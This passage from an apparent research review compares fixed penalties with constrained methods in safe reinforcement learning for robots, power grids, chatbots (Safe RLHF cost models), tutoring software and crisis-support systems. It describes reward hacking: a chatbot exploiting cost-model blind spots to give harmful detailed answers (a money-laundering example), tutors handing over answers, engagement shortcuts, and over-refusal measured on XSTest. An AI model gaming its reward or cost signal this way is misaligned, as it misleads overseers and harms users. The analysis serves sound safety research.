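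If the task reward is larger than the penalty, breaking a limit still lowers the score. But the penalty shrinks at the wrong moment, because the high torques and speeds that break limits also use a lot of power. The same fault can occur in any task that ends early on failure. A delivery vehicle that loses 0.1 reward per second and has no parcels left to deliver gains by crashing, unless the crash carries a large enough penalty.

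Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by making every reward term zero or positive. Instead of penalising the power $P$ used by the legs, they reward low power in proportion to $e^{-P/450}$, with $P$ in watts. The robot earns the full amount at 0 watts, 37 per cent of it at 450 and 14 per cent at 900. It can then never benefit from losing future reward. This follows from the formula, but they did not train a robot with ordinary penalties to measure how much difference the change makes.

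They compared the full set of limits with a version that kept only the limits on falls, impacts and body contact. The table shows the share of time each limit was exceeded in 5,000 simulated ten-second episodes.

| Limit | All limits | Only falls, impacts and body contact |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% |
| Leg-joint speed | 0% | 4.9% |
| Leg joints far from their normal position | 6.5% | 38.6% |
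| Walking speed | 11.6% | 22.7% |
| Foot sliding | 2.5% | 4.3% |

With all the limits in place, the robot had no falls, excessive impacts or forbidden contacts. It broke the walking-speed limit more often than any other because some targets were 2.5 metres ahead, exactly as far as it can walk in ten seconds at the permitted speed. The study did not test fixed penalties for exceeding the torque and speed limits, so it again compares leaving safety out with treating it separately from performance.

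### A heavy penalty and a safety proof

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, included fixed penalties in their comparison. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy that steers a vehicle into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. A main policy then learns the task. Whenever it proposes an action $u_0$, a filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action:

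$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in K(x)} \lVert u' - u_0 \rVert^2$$

The set $K(x)$ contains actions that keep a safe return possible from state $x$. The filter finds them by simulating the backup policy one or two seconds ahead.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which following the target path exactly would be unsafe. In one, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swings out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a drone had to fly a loop that rises to 3.5 metres under a ceiling of 3 metres. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a violation and the typical distance from the path, based on ten seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. The multiplier method and CPO both had a cost limit of zero.

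| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Fixed penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The heavy penalty was much safer than either method with a cost limit, so keeping the cost separate during training was no advantage here. The drone trained with the heavy penalty never rose more than 4 millimetres above the ceiling. But the penalty led to about twice the tracking error of PS2-RL on both tasks.

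A penalty weight between 1 and 1,000 might have narrowed that gap, but Yun and colleagues tried none. When the path is farthest from the centre of the lane, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path. The reward formula deducts 50 × (0.7/1.8)², or about 7.6 points per step, for that distance. Leaving the lane avoids that loss and, with a weight of 1, brings a penalty of only 1 point, so that weight was almost bound to fail. A weight of 1,000 is more than a hundred times what this rough calculation requires.

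The safety proof for PS2-RL assumes that the designer knows exactly how the vehicle responds to every action, with no randomness. It also assumes that the vehicle starts where the backup policy can bring it to safety, and that the controller acts often enough to prevent violations between decisions. Gusts of wind or faulty sensors would break these assumptions. The simulated vehicles followed the same equations that the filter used, so the perfect safety record shows how the method performs when its model is right. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

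### Power grids and chemical plants

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine simulated planning problems from industry. In one, the system schedules five generators over 24 hours, and a generator cannot restart immediately after stopping or change its output too quickly. In another, generators and batteries supply a small grid while one power line is switched off because of wildfire risk. Other problems involve maintaining compressors, managing stocks, blending materials and scheduling batches of chemicals.

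The researchers tested eight methods that treat cost separately from reward on eight main case studies. They considered a case solved reasonably well if a method came within 35 per cent of the best possible reward and kept its cost below 25. At least one method did so in five cases, including both electricity problems, but none did for blending or for either version of chemical scheduling.

Ramanujam and colleagues blame the structure of the problems. The policy either starts a machine or doesn't, so a small change in the policy can make a schedule impossible, and the resulting violation may appear only several steps later. The choice of algorithm also mattered. TRPO with a multiplier kept the cost below 25 in five of the eight cases, while another algorithm with a three-term multiplier did so in only one.

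The study has no reward-only or fixed-penalty group, unlike the power-plant study that compared fixed weights with a learned multiplier. Instead, for the cases without randomness, it uses a conventional optimisation program as the comparison, which found the best plan while meeting every constraint. A plant with an accurate model and predictable demand may therefore have little reason to accept the violations that come with a learned policy.

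The problems also differ in what they count as a safety cost. In the generator and battery scheduling problems, failing to supply customers lowers the reward at a fixed rate, so safety is weighted against performance. A generator schedule with a low safety cost can therefore still leave customers without power. In the problem of planning where to build new generators, the same failure adds to the safety cost, which is kept separate from the reward.

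### Safe training or a safe filter?

A machine may behave safely because of its training or because a separate controller, or filter, blocks its unsafe actions. Yun and colleagues tested which was true of their best drone policy by switching off its filter. All 1,000 flights stayed below the ceiling with the filter on, but every flight went above it with the filter off, by about half a metre on average at the highest point. Because the filter had always kept the drone below the ceiling, the policy had not learned to do so itself.

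Every flight was also safe when the filter was added to a policy trained without any safety measures, so the filter accounted for all the safety in this test. Training with the filter improved performance, reducing tracking errors by 41 to 45 per cent compared with adding it afterwards. The filter took about 0.6 milliseconds per decision, and the drone made a decision every 20 milliseconds.

For Raibo, by contrast, training probably accounts for most of the low violation rates, although the motors' physical limits may have helped to keep torque in range. Kim and colleagues describe no filter that blocked unsafe actions outdoors. The network chose a target position for each joint, and a standard controller turned these targets into torques. A filter like Yun and colleagues' would need to predict how the robot moves over loose planks and hidden objects, and engineers have no exact model of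 such ground.

Training limits the torque and speed of the lunar robot's legs, while a low-level controller enforces the limits of its arm motors. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues suggest adding a certified safety filter, because their training method makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

The simulators in *SafeOR-Gym* correct some of the policy's unsafe instructions. For example, if an instruction would change a generator's output too quickly, the simulator corrects it and adds the violation to the cost. Part of the reported cost therefore reflects unsafe instructions rather than damage. A real plant with equally reliable protective controls would suffer less harm than these costs suggest, but it would depend on those controls whenever the policy's instruction was unsafe.

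## Chatbots and tutoring software

Developers cannot directly measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, as they can count collisions in a simulator. They usually have to learn the reward, and any separate cost, from human judgements, and the learned cost may be wrong.

### One judgement for two goals

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called the reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices:

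$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model predicts that annotators will choose the first about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Detailed instructions are more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but a refusal is less harmful. An annotator who must pick one winner has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the reward model is trained only on the choice, not the reason for it.

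Annotators in the study agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, but only 61.7 per cent of judgements that combined the two. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements and fewer than 80 per cent of the combined ones.

### Two models and a multiplier

Safe RLHF keeps the two judgements apart from the start:

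1. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. Training maximises the reward under a limit on the average cost, using a multiplier that rises and falls as in the robot experiments.

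When answer $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model learns by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Rankings alone would not show where harm begins, so the multiplier would have no level to enforce.

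Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less, but training a model to meet that requirement was too hard, so they limited the average score instead. Under this limit, low scores on harmless answers can offset a high score on a harmful one.

Researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds, collecting new human judgements each time. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that made it misbehave. Human evaluators judged 53.08 per cent of the original chatbot's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final version's, and also found the final version more helpful. These figures compare the chatbot before and after a whole programme of safety training, so they do not show how much separating safety from performance contributed.

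Two other tests come closer to showing whether separation helps. In the first, Dai and colleagues trained on combined judgements of the first-round answers. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In the second, they kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the multiplier when judged by GPT-4. Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, and they give no harmful-answer rates for the fixed weights.

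*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found that separate judgements with a multiplier clearly outperformed a single combined judgement, but this comparison changed both the judgements and the training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained chatbot is to meet its limit, and replaces the average limit with one designed to hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost when the chatbot answers.

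Some later work still depends on the original cost model. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm with the reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released, so errors in those models carry over to its results.

### When the cost model is wrong

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the chatbot refuses, calling the idea dangerous and unethical. The cost model rates this refusal as unsafe.

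They then tested 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot. Its own cost model rated only 94 of them safe. A new cost model, trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. The older model had therefore wrongly flagged at least 620 safe answers. That result is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86 per cent that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. The new prompts may have contained more alarming words, or the two teams may have converted scores into labels differently.

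Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms on the rankings, which force the model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels, because five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels. But in the formula Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so there are twice as many label terms as ranking terms. The false alarms probably have another cause, such as the training data.

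The new method also replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on cost above the limit, as P3O does. On 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the new chatbot's answers to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness by 677 to 455, and for helpfulness by 602 to 503. The method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so these results do not show which change helped. On 120 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the new cost model rated 106 of the new chatbot's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. The new chatbot was trained with that same cost model, so this test favours it.

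A chatbot can exploit mistakes in a cost model just as it can in a reward model. Suppose it could answer a dangerous request in 100 ways, 20 of them harmful, and the cost model fails to flag three of the harmful ones. If those three are the most detailed, they get the highest reward at no measured cost. Training then favours them, and the chatbot may end up giving a harmful answer every time. A multiplier can make this worse, because it falls when the measured cost is below the limit.

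Pandit and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern. When asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF chatbot warns that this is illegal and then describes how to move the money. A single answer is not enough to show that training caused the behaviour. Retraining both models in every round gave Dai and colleagues some protection against such exploitation. Their figure of 2.45 per cent also comes from human labels, so it does not depend on the cost model being right.

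A chatbot can also keep its measured cost low by refusing too often. Pandit and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. By human judgement, the Safe RLHF chatbot responded properly to 221 of the harmless prompts and the new chatbot to 225. The older cost model's false alarms therefore did not lead to many more refusals, perhaps because the helpfulness reward discouraged them.

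### Engagement without learning

Tutoring software can harm pupils by keeping them busy without teaching them anything. In *MC-CPO*, the software chooses which concept a pupil works on next and is rewarded for the pupil's engagement. Three costs track harm to learning: a lack of progress, too little mental effort, and engagement that brings no gain in knowledge.

The constrained method sets a limit on each cost and enforces it with a multiplier. It also blocks a concept until the pupil's estimated mastery of every prerequisite reaches a threshold, so a pupil who has not learned algebra cannot get calculus exercises. The researchers compared this method with plain training, a fixed penalty, and a filter added after training.

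In the two smallest tests, a shortcut earns 1 point for engagement but teaches nothing, while teaching earns 0.6. In the larger tests, a neural network chooses among 15 or 25 concepts. The severity index rises with engagement and the three costs. A dash means the published tables give no figure.

| Test and measure | Plain training | Fixed penalty | Filter after training | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
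| One choice: engagement | 0.999 | – | 0.0005 | 0.600 |
| One choice: violations | 99.8% | – | 0% | 0.07% |
| Five concepts: engagement | 4.77 | – | 2.94 | 3.54 |
| Five concepts: shortcut taken | 93% | – | 0% | 30% |
| 15 concepts: engagement | 34.64 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 32.73 |
| 15 concepts: too little effort | 19.02 | 19.02 | 19.02 | 9.69 |
| 15 concepts: engagement without learning | 27.14 | 27.14 | 27.14 | 23.14 |
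| 25 concepts: severity index | 70.52 | 70.52 | 70.52 | 39.16 |

The filter did badly in the first test because the policy produced by plain training almost never taught, and the filter blocked the shortcut without replacing it with teaching. A filter that switched to teaching, the permitted action, would have received a reward of 0.6, the same as the constrained method. Training with a fixed penalty above 0.4 would also have achieved this, because the reward for the shortcut would then have been below 0.6. With five concepts, the constrained method still took the shortcut 30 per cent of the time, and results varied widely between random seeds.

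In the 25-concept test, the results were identical at every penalty weight. According to the paper, the safety term depended on how much the pupil learned at each step, which was close to zero, so even the largest weight had almost no effect. The chosen term was therefore too weak, but a penalty on the costs themselves might have worked.

The 15-concept test did penalise the costs directly, and the researchers call that penalty small relative to engagement. Based on the published averages, however, it would be about 27.6 points per episode, or 80 per cent of the engagement reward. A penalty that large should change the results at least slightly, so the identical figures suggest a fault in the comparison. The results therefore do not provide a fair test of weighted safety, although the study's design allows for one.

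It is also unclear how much the cost limits contributed. *MC-CPO* reports that the limits in its simulated tests were 1.02 times the costs of plain training. Plain training should meet such limits anyway, but the paper reports that it met none of them with 25 concepts. If the 1.02 figure is right, most of the improvement may have come from blocking concepts that would be taught too early in the sequence.

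Further simulations used records from two online learning platforms. On data from Junyi Academy in Taiwan, the constrained method raised estimated learning per episode by 18 per cent and reduced engagement by 3 per cent. On data from a Chinese mathematics platform, learning rose by 54 per cent and engagement fell by 7 per cent. But none of the method's ten training runs on the Junyi data met all three limits, and only two did on the Chinese data. The plain-training figures for the Chinese platform also match those from the 15-concept simulation, even though the Chinese simulation has 14 concepts and a different structure, so the Chinese result needs checking.

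In the Junyi records, 26.5 per cent of the interactions analysed were correct answers that did not raise the platform's rating of the pupil's mastery. The researchers count these as engagement without learning. Some may be ordinary practice, since a pupil may need several correct answers before the rating rises.

### What simulated students can show

*MC-CPO* tested its tutoring policies only on simulated pupils, using a formula to decide how much each one learned. The tests can therefore show whether a policy exploits the engagement reward, but not whether it would help real children learn. Other researchers use a language model as the student, which allows whole conversations.

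Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor this way. The reward was the share of attempts in which the student solved the problem after the lesson, minus a fixed penalty if a judge model objected to the teaching, for example because the tutor gave away the answer. Here the size of the penalty mattered a great deal:

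| Penalty weight | Answer given away | Gain in student's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |

The student's success rate is a poor measure of teaching, because a student who has just been told the answer can repeat it. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student on a similar new problem and hid everything the tutor had said. They also replaced the weighted penalty with two pass/fail conditions. If the tutor said something false or handed over the solution, the lesson received a fixed negative score, however much the student had learned. *PEARL* (2026) describes how the objectives whose scores vary most can dominate training when scores are averaged, a problem that the pass/fail conditions avoid.

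The tutor handed over the solution in 61 per cent of conversations without the pass/fail conditions and 31 per cent with them. The simulated student's normalised learning gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. A simulated student can therefore appear to learn about equally well from two tutors that teach quite differently. This comparison used only one seed.

How often a model gives away the answer also depends heavily on the test. Before any tutoring training, the same language model gave away the answer in 29 per cent of conversations in the 2025 study and 93 per cent in the 2026 study. The judges and conversation rules differed, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would do this in a classroom.

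*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to a tutor for medical trainees. If a response contained a serious medical error or was badly structured, a large penalty replaced the whole reward. The penalty applied to 8 to 12 per cent of attempts early in training and fewer than 2 per cent later. In a trial with 200 medical students, the tutor received the highest average rating of the systems compared, but ratings do not measure how much the students learned.

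### A safety reward for people in crisis

Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, made safety part of a single reward. Their system gives emotional support to people with distorted patterns of thought, such as expecting the worst. In simulated counselling sessions, a small network first learned to choose among ten strategies, including a crisis response such as directing the person to a hotline or hospital. Its choices then guided the training of a language model.

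The reward was the sum of scores for the person's improvement, the fit of the strategy, and safety. Zhong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a safe response to a high-risk person approaches 100 per cent as the penalty for an unsafe one grows without limit. They used much smaller values. A crisis response earned 4 points when the risk was high and lost 2 when there was no risk, while missing a high-risk case lost only 1.

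These numbers can favour doing nothing when the risk is uncertain. Suppose a system must judge the risk itself and could earn 1.8 points for choosing the right ordinary strategy when there is no danger. If $p$ is the probability of high risk, a crisis response scores more when

$$4p - 2(1-p) > -p + 1.8(1-p)$$

Ignoring later rewards, this requires $p$ to be above about 43 per cent, so a person with a 40 per cent chance of being at high risk would get an ordinary response.

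In tests, the finished language models failed to recognise 20.3, 30.5 or 40.7 per cent of high-risk cases, depending on their base model. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the test had only about 59 such cases. The best model would then have missed 12 of them.

Removing the safety reward raised the missed share from 31 to 64 per cent in one version, so including it helped. Zhong and colleagues did not test a version with a separate cost limit, so their study cannot show whether separating safety from performance would have reduced the misses further.

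In a separate test, the strategy network chose the crisis response in 80.7 per cent of 938 high-risk samples and raised a false alarm in 3.05 per cent of normal samples. Its training input included the correct risk level, so a fixed rule could have required the network to choose a crisis response whenever the risk was high. Such a rule cannot help when the language model, which has to recognise the danger from the conversation, fails to do so.
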